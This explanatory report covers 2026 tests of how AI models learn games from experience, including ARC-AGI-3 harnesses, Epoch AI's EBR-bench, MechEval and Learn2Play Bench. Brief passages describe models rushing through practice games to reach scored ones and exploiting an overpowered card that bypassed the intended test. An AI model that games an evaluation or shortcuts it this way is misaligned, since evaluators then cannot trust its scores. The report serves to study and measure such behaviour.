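With the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. The Foundation offers no explanation. At low effort, a model may reason privately, and the harness then discards that reasoning. With no reasoning effort, it may put more of its thinking into the visible notes, which the harness keeps. If so, the Standard score depends partly on how a model takes notes. Around the start of June, the Foundation had already changed its instructions to invite models to carry notes forward,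 because the GPT and Gemini models had responded to the original wording differently from the others.

More reasoning usually made the run cheaper. The Standard run cost about half as much at max effort as with no reasoning, probably because a model that has learned how a game works finishes it in fewer turns. Even the cheapest run in the table cost about $315 for each of the 55 games, while the Foundation paid people about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

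With the Provider Adapter harness, reasoning effort made little difference to the score. The gap between max and high effort is less than the 1.8 points that one game is worth, so it doesn't show which setting is better. Scores this close to the ceiling also can't distinguish strong models from each other.

OpenAI's July explanation does not easily account for the score of 96.7% with no reasoning effort. If the model did no private reasoning, it had none to retain, so the improvement over 35.2% must have come from compaction or a fuller record of the game. A test that switched on one setting at a time would show which setting was responsible.

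### Memory, familiar puzzles or better learning

Memory handling explains a large part of the rise. Astra's weights were the same in both harnesses, so nothing else can account for the difference between its scores. But memory handling doesn't explain the difference between models, because Astra is much better at these games with either harness. With the Standard harness, OpenAI's score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months. With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra scored at least 96.7% on the harder set.

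Other harnesses have produced even larger gains, though mostly on public games. One from Duke lets a model read files, search them and run commands. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, it raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of TR87, but the model scored 0% on BP35 with or without it. The harness may suit some games better than others, because its developers designed it around a small set of public games, including ls20 and ft09. BP35 is also a game that few people finished. Whatever the reason, the model presumably failed to work out what to do in BP35, and tools and memory didn't help.

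Companies that sell agent software have reported near-perfect scores with models that did poorly in official tests. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that figure for Opus 5 with a general-purpose harness. Agno's *ARC-AGI Arcade* lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 96% on the public games in a "cold" run, apparently one without knowledge saved from earlier play. Its "warm" runs reached 100%. Agno also lists Grok 4.6, which officially scored 2.11%, at 89% in a run seeded from GPT-5.6. Outside teams report their own scores on public games, and the ARC Prize Foundation doesn't normally verify them, under the rules in its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

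These figures suggest that the models of July could do much more than their official scores implied. However, they are poor evidence about learning, because anyone can study the public games beforehand. The seeded run shows how much saved knowledge could help a model that had struggled to learn the games itself. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) also assumes that language models may know the public games. It reports those games separately and bases its main results on 20 unpublished families of games that its researchers built.

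Better harnesses also need a capable model. The first milestone prize in the Foundation's 2026 competition went to a small open model that plays by writing and running Python, much as the Duke harness allows. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026), the model's team at Tufa Labs credited its gains to better base models and to using images as well as text. The team's handmade tools made the model play worse.

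Training on similar puzzles is harder to rule out. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. As with the Foundation's earlier puzzles, a developer could train a model on many similar games, rewarding it for exploring and for recovering from mistakes, without seeing the private ones. Anthropic's methods and the scores don't show whether this happened, but a private benchmark with different games is a partial check.

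Guanghan Ning's Witness is a private set of interactive puzzle games. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, statistically level with Fable 5 and Kimi K3. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3, where the score rose about twentyfold. It stated the hidden rules of one puzzle built from common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning said this pattern fits training on data specific to the genre.

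Greg Kamradt, the Foundation's president, replied that a puzzle with conventional mechanics may not test novelty, and that a poor result on one unusual game could be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite being far behind overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved more broadly on Witness, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. He expects developers to focus their training mostly on the best-known benchmark first, then widen the range as researchers add harder cases, as happened with coding.

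Ning's results make it likely that part of Opus 5's rise was specific to games like those in ARC-AGI-3. They can't show how large that part was, because the two benchmarks use different games and scales. They also don't cover Astra, which made the larger jump in points.

There is some evidence of more general learning outside the puzzle genre. The post *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text-based adventure game* describes a ten-room game that its author built in April to test new models. The player has to collect three keys and operate a crank that turns one of the rooms. Opus 5 was the first model to solve it. This is a single game, and the author had already written about it online, but it has little in common with the coloured grids of ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI also points to a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended.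 That is weaker evidence, because much of what the model had learned about the original game would still apply to the sequel.

Astra's efficient play is also evidence of better learning. Astra is very unlikely to have finished almost all of the semi-private games, in half the usual number of moves, by recalling solutions, because those games have so little in common with the public ones. But extensive practice at a genre can teach a player how to explore and what to look for, which would also save moves in a new game. A model trained this way would have learned how to learn games of this kind, but it might not be as quick at learning an unfamiliar laboratory procedure or computer network, which is what matters for release.

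### Unseen games after Astra

Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, and his colleagues argued that AI systems still can't play a game they have never seen, though people find this easy. NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* summarises their case. Programs that learn by trial and error master one game over millions of plays and can fail when the colours or positions change. Planning programs need a fast and accurate simulation, which most video games don't provide. Language models do surprisingly badly at unfamiliar games, and their successes at known ones often depend on software written for that game.

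The part about language models fit the March 2026 scores well, but it no longer holds for small turn-based games. Astra reached 62.7% on games it hadn't seen with a harness that contained no game-specific help, and almost 100% with general memory features. The researchers had also argued that language models lack a way to build up and refine knowledge over long interaction. Compaction and symbolic notes now give them one, at least for the length of an ARC-AGI-3 game.

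Togelius and colleagues set a more demanding standard, that a system should be able to learn any new game from scratch in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours. People usually need only minutes for an ARC-AGI-3 game, and the game doesn't advance until the player moves, so Astra's result doesn't show how well a model would learn a long game that runs in real time.

OpenAI's announcement included a statement from Kamradt calling Astra "a meaningful step change in frontier-model performance". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day date the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to about this time, and perhaps to this model. The Foundation had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this when Astra came close to a perfect score. The games have a narrow format and fixed goals, and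 the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. The Foundation thinks they don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. It is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and the ability of AI systems to improve themselves.

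## Learning a board game by repeated play: Epoch AI's EBR-bench

EBR-bench tests whether a model improves with practice by having it play one long board game ten times. An ARC-AGI-3 score, by contrast, covers only a player's first encounter with a short game. A job or a laboratory technique takes much longer to learn, and people get better at it with repetition. In July 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that built EBR-bench, found almost no improvement with practice. By October, it had measured gains of two to five objectives out of 21 in some newer models, although it had also changed the test several times since July.

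### Why this game, and how a run works

In Earthborne Rangers, a player explores a wilderness, gets past creatures and obstacles, and pursues missions. Epoch AI wanted a game that models would play badly at first but could improve at without any obvious barrier. Earthborne Rangers is obscure enough that models probably haven't memorised it. It consists almost entirely of cards, so a model can play it through text, and poor vision is unlikely to be the main cause of a low score. It also rewards both long-term strategy and good decisions from turn to turn. An experienced player needs two to four hours for the part of the game in the test, and may need dozens of playthroughs to master it.

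A playthrough covers the first five in-game days of a campaign that normally lasts 20 to 25. The model can complete up to 21 objectives, including missions, rewards and certain notable events, but has to discover what they are. It receives a short version of the rules and can open the full rulebook, look up cards and view the map. Because it has the rules from the start, the model has less to discover than in ARC-AGI-3. It mainly has to find out which goals count and how to play well.

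By default, a run consists of eight practice playthroughs followed by two scored ones, and the model is told this in advance. The topline score comes from the better of the two scored playthroughs. Epoch AI repeats the run five times for each model, or ten in older tests.

The model's weights stay fixed throughout, so it can carry lessons forward only as text. A single playthrough fills its context several times over, so the model has to summarise what came earlier. This process, called compaction, normally starts at 250,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one). The model can also write notes in a separate directory, which is the only dependable way to preserve specific details. What it retains from the first playthrough by the tenth depends on how well it summarised and took notes.

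### Fatigue and the choice of deck

In Earthborne Rangers, the equivalent of damage is fatigue, which takes cards off the top of the player's deck. When the deck runs out, the in-game day ends. The deck therefore serves as the player's health, remaining time and stock of future cards.

Creatures and obstacles cause fatigue unless the player deals with them. An expert uses few resources to neutralise them each round and keeps enough for the objectives. According to Epoch AI, the models often went straight for an objective, took avoidable fatigue and left useful resources unused.

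| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | about 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | about 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | about 5.3 |

A simple formula reproduces the last column. The deck has 24 cards. If one card leaves it each round in normal play, presumably because the player draws it, and fatigue removes f more, then

rounds per day = 24 / (1 + f)

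For the two models, this gives 24 / 3.1, or 7.7 rounds. Their fatigue was about halfway between the expert's and random play's, but their number of rounds was much closer to random play's. Over five days, the expert would get about 75 rounds and the models about 39, so the models would have far less time to complete objectives.

The formula also implies that the same reduction in fatigue helps a better player more. If fatigue fell by one card per round, random play would last about 1.5 rounds longer each day, while the models would last about 3.7 rounds longer. A model that was slowly learning to avoid fatigue might therefore show little progress in its score at first. An evaluator who tracked fatigue as well as objectives would be more likely to notice this learning.

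Players build their deck before each playthrough, and this is their most important decision. Epoch AI estimates that the strongest deck may allow a maximum score twice as high as the weakest. Four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles combine into 32 broad types of deck. Eight practice playthroughs are too few to try them all, but practice doesn't count towards the score, so a player can safely compare several promising types.

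### The flat scores of July 2026

For its launch report on 1 July, Epoch AI had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 play the game 30 times in a row. At the time, the score was based on the last fifth of the playthroughs. All three models' scores stayed roughly flat and far below the 20 objectives that one experienced player had completed.

The models had some skill at the game. Epoch AI guessed that a new human player would complete between zero and eight objectives on the first attempt, mostly towards the lower end, and expected the models to start better than many beginners. But neither their play nor their handling of fatigue improved with practice. Gemini's fatigue was very low in playthroughs 21 to 24 only because it was ending its last practice games as quickly as possible to reach the scored ones.

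The models also experimented little with decks. Each used one deck type in at least half of its practice playthroughs, and at least one model never tried another type. Newer models were no better. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as the more recent Opus 4.8. A model that never changes its deck can't find out that another would have worked better, however carefully it records what happened.

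A flat score could mean that the models didn't find useful lessons, or that they couldn't apply them. To help distinguish the two, Epoch AI gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice that one experienced player could think of. With the guide, the models completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives than in the basic ten-playthrough test, depending on the model, but remained well below the expert. Epoch AI considered this a modest gain from what was essentially an answer key, which suggested that the models had trouble applying good advice.

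That conclusion became weaker on 27 July, when Epoch AI replaced the guide with one that recommended a particular deck and listed the steps to follow. The new guide improved scores by more than the old one, so the models could evidently use advice better than the first experiment had suggested, as long as it was specific enough. However, a model that follows detailed instructions hasn't learned the game from experience. The guide's effect shows how much good notes from someone else could help a model that can't write them itself.

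The launch results came from only one to three runs per model, so they could have missed a small improvement. Later tests used at least ten runs per model and, at the end of July, still found learning gains that were either indistinguishable from zero or negative. This makes the original finding fairly solid for the models of the time in this set-up. In informal experiments, Epoch AI also let models run code or use the coding tools Claude Code and Codex, but saw no significant improvement.

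Epoch AI concluded that models remained fairly limited by what their training covered. It thought focused training could plausibly improve their play, and that AI companies probably just hadn't made this a priority. Such training would raise the first score but wouldn't necessarily make a model learn more from practice.

### The ablated learning score

To separate the two, Epoch AI introduced its own version of the learning gain, the ablated learning score, on 27 July. An ablation is an experiment that removes part of a set-up to see what difference it makes, and here the missing part is the practice. In addition to the normal run, the model does a fresh run of only two playthroughs, with instructions to score as high as possible immediately. If T₁₀ is the topline score from the ten-playthrough run and T₂ the topline score from the short run, then

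ablated learning score = T₁₀ − T₂

Two invented models show why a high score need not involve learning.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives in playthroughs 9 and 10 of the long run | 11 and 13 | 9 and 7 |
| Topline score after practice (T₁₀) | 13 | 9 |
| Objectives in the two playthroughs of the short run | 13 and 10 | 3 and 4 |
| Topline score without practice (T₂) | 13 | 4 |
| Ablated learning score | 13 − 13 = 0 | 9 − 4 = 5 |

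Model C would rank higher on a leaderboard, but it gained nothing from eight practice playthroughs, while Model D more than doubled its score. Both topline scores are the better of two playthroughs, so the advantage of having two chances should roughly cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other.

This pattern occurs in real results, though the difference in score can be small. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, which gives AI systems sequences of related tasks, reports average performance and average gain separately. GPT-5.4 had slightly higher average performance than Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 (0.189 against 0.185) but a smaller average gain (0.189 against 0.241).

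Comparing the start and end of the same run can overstate how much a model learned. Early playthroughs don't count, so the model may explore or not try very hard. Gemini's rush through its last practice games shows how misleading practice scores can be. If a model rushed like that at the start of a run and then played normally, it would seem to have learned a lot.

The short run avoids this problem, but it still includes some learning, because a model can use what it learned in the first playthrough during the second. A very fast learner's learning score would therefore be too low. A model that mastered the game in one playthrough would score zero, the same as a model that already knew how to play. An evaluator looking for sudden jumps in learning ability would have to examine the first playthrough separately to distinguish them.

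The score can also be negative. Epoch AI attributes July's poor learning scores to poor notes. That makes sense, because a model that records a wrong conclusion and keeps following it can do worse than one that starts fresh.

### The human study

Epoch AI's first human baseline came from a single experienced player looking back on a recent game. From 15 July to 15 August 2026, Epoch AI ran a study with 15 people who had varying experience of games in general and of Earthborne Rangers. Two dropped out early, and Epoch AI excluded their results.

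Like the models, the participants had ten playthroughs, and they could spend up to 60 hours on them. They earned $30 an hour, with a bonus of 25% for a topline score of at least 10 and 50% for at least 15. These bonuses gave them more reason to play well than the ARC Prize Foundation's flat bonus for finishing a game. They played through a text interface built on the same game engine, with some colours and boxes added for readability. Epoch AI gave them essentially the same information as the models and asked them not to use the internet. Anyone who wanted to stop early had to declare beforehand that the next two playthroughs would be the scored ones, so they couldn't choose their best games afterwards.

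The best human score so far is all 21 objectives. The average is harder to interpret because it comes from only 13 people, whom the benchmark's creators found through their personal and professional networks. If the two who left did so because the game frustrated them, the average of the others is also somewhat too high.

Epoch AI had to calculate learning gains differently for people, because a person who has played twice can't forget the game and start again, as a model can with an empty context and no notes. It subtracted the better of each person's first two scores from their final topline score. In principle, it could have given one group of people two playthroughs and another group ten. But with so few participants and such different levels of experience, it would have been hard to separate the effect of practice from the differences between the groups.

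This method may overstate how much people learned, because they knew that their early playthroughs didn't count. Epoch AI reviewed the records and found that participants made an earnest effort from the start. It also expects that first scores would have been fairly low anyway, because the game is hard to learn. The bias is therefore probably small, but a gain of five objectives still wouldn't mean quite the same thing for a person as for a model.

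### One overpowered card

In September, GPT-6 Astra, which had just come close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, achieved the perfect scores mentioned earlier. Those scores relied on a card that, according to Epoch AI, lets a player bypass much of the strategy the test is meant to measure, including managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. Earlier models had used the card too, but none had worked out how to exploit it fully, as the best human participant had.

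On 22 September, Epoch AI banned the card and removed it from all the reference material. It accepted that Astra's approach was legitimate, but wanted to measure how well models learn the whole game, not whether they discover "one weird trick". It reran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 without the card and replaced their published scores. Astra's published score also comes from a run without the card. The ban made no significant difference to the topline score in tests of several models other than Astra, so Epoch AI kept the remaining older scores.

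Banning the card makes sense for a measure of all-round play. A model that has found the card gets a perfect score whether or not it understands anything else, so the test can't separate it from a better player. But discovering a powerful shortcut through practice is also learning, and someone deciding whether to release a model would want to know about it. Attackers who break into computer networks, for example, often need only one weakness. Epoch AI plans to keep running new models with the card allowed as a side experiment, which should preserve some of this information.

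Astra's perfect scores don't show whether it discovered the card's power during practice or recognised it from the rulebook and card list before playing. Comparing its ten-playthrough and two-playthrough scores, with the card allowed in both, would help settle this. If it also got perfect scores in the two-playthrough runs, practice probably contributed little.

The ban also makes the comparison with people slightly unfair to models that played under it. The human study ended more than a month before the card was banned, so the best human score comes from an easier version of the game. Epoch AI now reports that frontier models score above the median human on average and occasionally match the best one.

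### Learning gains in October

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that, in one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two. Other frontier models gained between two and three. In July, the gains had been zero or negative. Epoch AI also noticed that more capable models wrote better notes and tended to have higher learning scores.

A gain of five objectives is almost a quarter of the scale, and more than the 2 to 3.5 objectives that the original strategy guide added for the July models. Opus 5.5 therefore seems to have gained more from its own practice than its predecessors did from an expert's advice, although the models and the test version were different.

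The smaller gains are less certain, because scores vary from run to run. Suppose the standard deviation of a model's topline score is two objectives (an invented figure) and the evaluator does five runs of each length. The standard error of the learning score is then 2 × √(1/5 + 1/5), or about 1.3 objectives, and a 90% confidence interval extends about 2.1 objectives in each direction. A gain of two could easily be due to chance, while a gain of five would be much larger than run-to-run variation would normally produce. But five was the best result among several models and settings, and the best of many results is usually partly due to luck.

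The setting matters too, but Epoch AI's statement doesn't identify it. Since September, Epoch AI has planned to test each new model with the card banned, with the card allowed, and with the card banned but several copies of the model working together. In the last setting, a head agent can assign up to four subagents to play different games at the same time. Epoch AI added this option because models kept repeating the same strategies, and it hoped subagents would explore more widely. A gain of five objectives could therefore come from discovering one card, better teamwork or better learning by a single agent.

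Epoch AI had also changed the test. The instructions it used after 21 August were clearer that the model had to discover the 21 objectives, and were closer to what the human participants had read. On 27 August, it fixed a bug in the game engine. A change that makes the game easier should raise the short-run and long-run scores alike and mostly cancel out when one is subtracted from the other. But clearer instructions might raise the long-run score more, because the model has more time to explore. Better models probably explain much of the rise in learning scores, but part of it may come from the changes to the test.

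Less public information is now available for tracking such gains over time. The public charts show topline scores, but Epoch AI has analysed the learning experiments internally since September and plans to publish only notable results in articles.

### Whether the test gets the best out of models

Epoch AI hired Generality Labs, an organisation that audits benchmarks, to review EBR-bench. The auditors reviewed the original version on 31 July, four days after Epoch AI had replaced it. They called the game "extremely well constructed" but thought it less successful as a test of learning. They wrote that it "may measure continual learning" but "frustrates and weakens itself through under-eliciting", meaning that the models might learn more if the set-up made learning easier. The auditors gave no overall verdict because they hadn't yet standardised their format. By October they had, and they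 rated Epoch AI's chess-puzzle benchmark "Verified".

| What the auditors suggested | What Epoch AI did | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off notes or compaction to see what each contributes | Used runs with less practice instead | Models need compaction several times per playthrough |
| Make models reorganise their notes regularly | Declined | Whether a model does this by itself is an important ability |
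| Allow many more playthroughs | Tried 18, then stopped | They cost much more and had little effect |
| Warn models before compaction and time it to fit the breaks in the game | Declined | Coping with compaction is an important ability |
| Use one compaction method for all models | Declined | Users will probably have the developer's own method |

The auditors found that models left contradictions in their notes and often filled them with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. Epoch AI wants to know how models perform "out of the box", and for that purpose, poor notes should count against a model. But a user could instruct the model to tidy its notes after every game, so a low score is weak evidence that the model will also learn slowly for a user who puts effort into it. Epoch AI accepts this and says that the test probably doesn't measure the upper limit of what models can learn.

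Epoch AI may need to reconsider its decision to drop the 18-playthrough runs. It cited consistent null results, but it had gathered them by September, largely from models that had gained little from ten playthroughs. A model that gains five objectives from ten playthroughs might well gain more from 18. Cost is a fair objection, but Epoch AI could limit it by reserving the longer runs for models that have already improved over ten playthroughs.

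Epoch AI's own data support the auditors' concern about compaction. In August, Epoch AI compared the 250,000-token limit with a limit of about 90% of each model's maximum context. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher with the lower limit, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. One objective is worth about 4.8 points, so these differences amount to 2.8 and 2.5 objectives. That is as much as most frontier models gained from practice in October. The other three models' scores changed by less than one objective. Epoch AI now uses the lower limit for every model except the Fable series.

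Epoch AI found the case for a single compaction method compelling, but decided it was more important to test models as people are likely to use them. ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness is based on similar reasoning. The drawback is that a model may score higher on learning because its developer's summarising software is better, so a difference between two companies' products doesn't necessarily mean that one underlying model learns faster.

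## Measuring how much experience a model needs

Epoch AI's learning score shows how much eight practice games improved a model's result, but not how many of those games the model needed. A model that stops improving after the third game can get the same score as one that improves only in the eighth. Three tests from 2026 follow the learning curve more closely, using units of experience that range from a single event in a game to a whole game or a finished piece of work.

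### MechEval: one rule at a time

Onoda and colleagues built MechEval to test systems, such as their own WARC, that predict the next screen of an ARC-AGI-3 game. A score over whole screens would be of little use because an average move changes only about 49 of the 4,096 cells, so copying the last screen already gets 98.8% of cells right. A system that also predicted half of the changes would get 99.4%, which looks like almost no improvement.

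Scoring only the changed cells solves this problem, but an average over all changes would mostly measure whether the system had learned the most frequent mechanics. A move-counting bar changes at almost every step, for example, while a key rotates only when the player steps on a certain tile. MechEval therefore tracks each mechanic separately.

The researchers added code to the games that records which mechanics operate at each step and which cells they change. They covered 20 of the 25 public games and identified 81 mechanics. They kept the 69 that operated at least three times in a typical recording and visibly changed the screen. This leaves out one-off events, such as picking up the only key on a level, although a player may have to understand them to win.

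Each time a mechanic operates, the system gets one exposure to it. MechEval has the system predict the result before seeing it, then plots the accuracy of these predictions against the number of earlier exposures. It replays 279 recordings of people playing, each cut off when the player finishes level 2, so every system sees the same events in the same order. If each system chose its own moves, a better explorer would meet some mechanics sooner and more often. The recordings don't include what the players expected to happen, so MechEval has no human baseline.

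### From a score series to exposures needed

Onoda and colleagues summarised a curve in one number using trials to criterion, a measure borrowed from research on human and animal learning. It counts how many trials a learner needs before it responds reliably, for example by giving ten correct answers in a row. In MechEval, the criterion is 80% accuracy on the changed cells. The number of exposures needed is the smallest number from which accuracy stays at or above 80% until the data end.

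Here is an invented series for one mechanic.

| Earlier exposures | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 5 | 40 | 85 | 60 | 75 | 82 | 90 | 88 | 95 | 92 |

Accuracy first passes 80% after two exposures but then drops to 60%, perhaps because the tile rotated a shape the system hadn't seen before. It stays above 80% from five exposures onwards, so the system needed five. If the last value were 78%, the mechanic would count as not learned, and MechEval would use nine, the last exposure, when calculating the median. The result also depends partly on how many exposures the data cover. If the data had ended after two, the same system would have counted as learning the mechanic in two.

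In the real data, each point on a curve is an average over all the recordings that got that far. The results for six methods were:

| Method | Median exposures needed | Mechanics not learned |
|---|---|---|
| WARC | 74 | 18.8% |
| WARC with a running memory and fixed weights | 87 | 84.1% |
| WARC without earlier training on other games | 105 | 51.2% |
| Looking up similar earlier moves | 109 | 76.8% |
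| WARC with fixed weights | 114 | 85.5% |
| DreamerV3 | 114 | 90.8% |

The median can mislead without the last column, because mechanics that a system never learns still count toward it, at whatever exposure the data ended. The version with a running memory has a lower median than the one without earlier training, although it learned only about one in six mechanics and the other learned about half. WARC's lead doesn't depend on this, because it also learned a far larger share of the mechanics. Its median was 61 with the criterion at 70% and 77 with it at 90%, and it stayed in first place in both cases.

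When the researchers also let the version with a running memory update its weights, it learned as many mechanics as WARC. This supports their view that the weight updates caused the fast learning.

Even so, 74 exposures is a lot. In a typical recording, a mechanic operates only 30 times before the player finishes level 2, so people seem to need far fewer exposures. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because a player can win without predicting 80% of the changed cells.

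A system could also reach the criterion by memorising particular moves. To check for this, the researchers let WARC learn from one recording and then predict others with its weights fixed. After 10 to 19 exposures, it correctly predicted about 80% of the changed cells for key presses in situations it had not seen, and about 70% for unfamiliar clicks. For clicks on level 2, which it hadn't reached, it correctly predicted only about 40%. It had evidently learned some general rules, but they didn't always carry over. It also applied some of them too widely. After learning how an object moves, it tended to predict that the object would pass through the first wall it met.

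Accurate predictions don't guarantee good play. The researchers combined WARC with a simple search program that chose the action WARC predicted would lead to the most unfamiliar screen. This raised the program's official action-efficiency score from 0.15 to 0.46 out of 100, with a limit of 1,000 moves per game. With perfect predictions taken from the game itself, the program still scored only 1.39, because it had no information about the goal.

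### Learn2Play Bench: whole games with hidden rules

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested complete agents in *Learn2Play Bench*. These agents have to explore and plan as well as predict. The researchers wrote 20 text games with hidden rules, some of them contrary to common sense, as Liu and colleagues had recommended for future benchmarks. In one game, stealing a coworker's lunch leads to a promotion, but hard work doesn't.

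In another game, Poisoner, the agent picks dishes for a king and infers his tastes from what he accepts. In Haunted Inn, it assigns guests to rooms without breaking taboos it has to discover. The agent chooses from a list of valid actions, reads what happens and gets a score at the end. It then plays again with the same weights and whatever experience its harness has kept.

Ten of the games are identical each time. The other ten change their visible details, such as the menu or the guests, but keep the same rules, so an agent that only remembers which action worked will do badly in them. Fifteen games last five rounds each. The five hardest last ten rounds each and count three times as much in the averages. Each agent goes through every game's rounds three times, starting afresh each time.

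Li and colleagues report four measures: the peak score, the average score, the late score minus the early score, and the slope of a straight line fitted to all the scores. The early and late scores are averages over the first and last two rounds, or the first and last three in the longer games. Li and colleagues call the difference between these two scores "Learning Gain", but it compares two parts of the same run rather than a run with practice and one without.

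In GemForge, players combine ingredients to make gems. One agent running Claude Opus 5 scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83 in its five rounds. Its average rose by 19.5 points, from 63.5 in the early rounds to 83 in the late ones, and the slope was 7.6 points per round. The agent looks like a fast learner because it needed only one round of experience to reach 80% of its own peak, but that peak was only about 10% of the highest possible score, 791. An evaluator measuring how much experience a model needs therefore has to base the target score on the task rather than on the model's own best result.

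The agent uses a method called EvoTest, which rewrites its instructions between rounds. The agent had tried only one combination of two valuable gems, which failed. Its new instructions ruled out a group of combinations, most of which the agent had never tried.

Across all the games, Li and colleagues express scores as a percentage of the best known or estimated score. The table shows some of the results. OpenCode is an open-source harness for coding agents.

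| Player | Late minus early | Slope per round | Peak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best person in each game | 21.6 | 7.33 | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 27.1 | 6.59 | 81.8 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, OpenCode | 23.0 | 5.22 | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenCode | 23.8 | 5.88 | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenCode | 21.3 | 5.13 | 74.5 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 22.2 | 5.66 | 74.3 | 54.8 |
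| Qwen 3.8 Max, OpenCode | 25.2 | 6.30 | 72.5 | 51.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenCode | 14.5 | 3.71 | 57.0 | 41.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, no memory between rounds | −5.1 | −1.08 | 53.4 | 36.6 |
| Average of all people | 10.4 | 2.72 | 43.6 | 31.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini, OpenCode | 9.2 | 1.83 | 34.0 | 22.3 |

The agent without memory is a useful control because it couldn't learn from one round to the next. Its peak was still almost 17 points above its average, because a peak is the best of several attempts. The peak is therefore a poor measure of learning. The late-minus-early difference does better on this check, since it was negative for this agent and almost zero for two other models without memory.

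Among the models in OpenCode, Opus 5.5 had the highest scores and Qwen 3.8 Max improved the most. But Qwen improved only 2.2 points more than Opus, and the standard deviation between runs is about four points. With three runs per game, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Changing the harness had a larger effect. Moving GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenCode to OpenAI's Codex raised its late-minus-early difference from 14.5 to 22.2, and Opus 5 also improved more in Anthropic's Claude Code. As with ARC-AGI-3, a test with a single common harness would have underestimated what these models can learn in the products people use.

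How the harness stores experience also affects how much a model improves. Kimi K3 improved more when the harness kept the full record of earlier rounds than when it used any of four methods that condensed the record into lessons or instructions. But Opus 5 improved slightly more with one of the condensing methods than with the full record.

### Learning when the details change

Li and colleagues also ran the changing games with the same details in every round, to measure how the changes affected improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.90 points per round when the details stayed the same and by 2.23 when they changed. With changing details, Opus 5's rate fell only from 4.10 to 3.51, and Qwen's rose slightly.

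In one round of the office game SynergyCorp, three models met the same set of new bosses and had 30 actions to please them. Opus 5 had learned which objects on a boss's desk indicate which preferences, so it often chose the right action immediately and scored 137, the maximum. Sonnet 5 tested each boss's preferences from scratch and scored 67. In a run of another game, Poisoner, GPT-5 Mini repeatedly served the first dish on the menu, even though the menu kept changing and the king had rejected dishes in that position. These are individual cases, but the skill they illustrate, applying what was learned to new situations, matters after release because a model rarely meets exactly the same situation twice.

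An agent can learn the rules and still do badly. In Haunted Inn, Opus 5 correctly stated the taboos but used up the safe rooms too early and had none left for a later guest. In the next round, it reserved rooms for the guests with the fewest options. From the score alone, the first round would look like a failure to learn, although the agent had learned the rules and only planned poorly.

### People, agents and setbacks

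For the human baseline, Li and colleagues paid 21 to 30 college students to play each game. The students weren't allowed to use AI tools or write code, and the highest scorers earned extra.

The top row of the table combines the best participant in each game, so it doesn't describe any one person. It also compares the best of more than 20 people with an agent's average over three runs. The best people still scored higher than these agents, but the average student participant scored lower than every model in OpenCode except GPT-5 Mini, and much lower than most of them.

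Li and colleagues also found that after a drop in score, people reached a new personal best in the next round in 13 of 39 cases (33%), and agents in 52 of 238 (22%). People also varied their play more. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between their actions in consecutive rounds averaged 0.54, compared with 0.66 for agents. Li and colleagues suggest that people are more willing to change strategy, while agents tend to repeat one that works fairly well.

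This explanation is plausible, but the figures on setbacks are weak evidence for it. With only 39 human cases, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, even if all the cases were independent, which they weren't. Li and colleagues took the human figures from the top three players in each game, chosen for their high peaks, which favours people who recovered from a bad round. The agents were six versions of Opus 5, including the one without memory, which couldn't respond to a setback at all. The comparison left out OpenCode and Claude Code, in which Opus 5 learned better.

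People don't always keep exploring, either. In Model Auditor, the player investigates an unknown machine and then predicts its outputs. The two people with the highest peaks each tested the machine 40 times in one of the first two rounds, but didn't test it at all in the last round. Successful agents wrote programs to work out the machine's rules and check whether another set of rules would fit as well.

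### Continual Learning Bench: the same work with and without experience

Continual Learning Bench is a learning test for professional work. Researchers at Berkeley, Snorkel AI and the University of Wisconsin–Madison published it in June 2026, and it is unrelated to Tencent's similarly named CL-bench. It gives a system a series of related items in each of six domains.

| Domain | Items | What the system can learn |
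|---|---|---|
| Database questions | 40 | How an unfamiliar database stores its data |
| Software repair | 19 | Where things are in two codebases |
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which channels exist, including silent ones |
| Disease forecasting | 20 | Which factors predict survival across studies |
| Poker | 120 | The fixed habits of each opponent |
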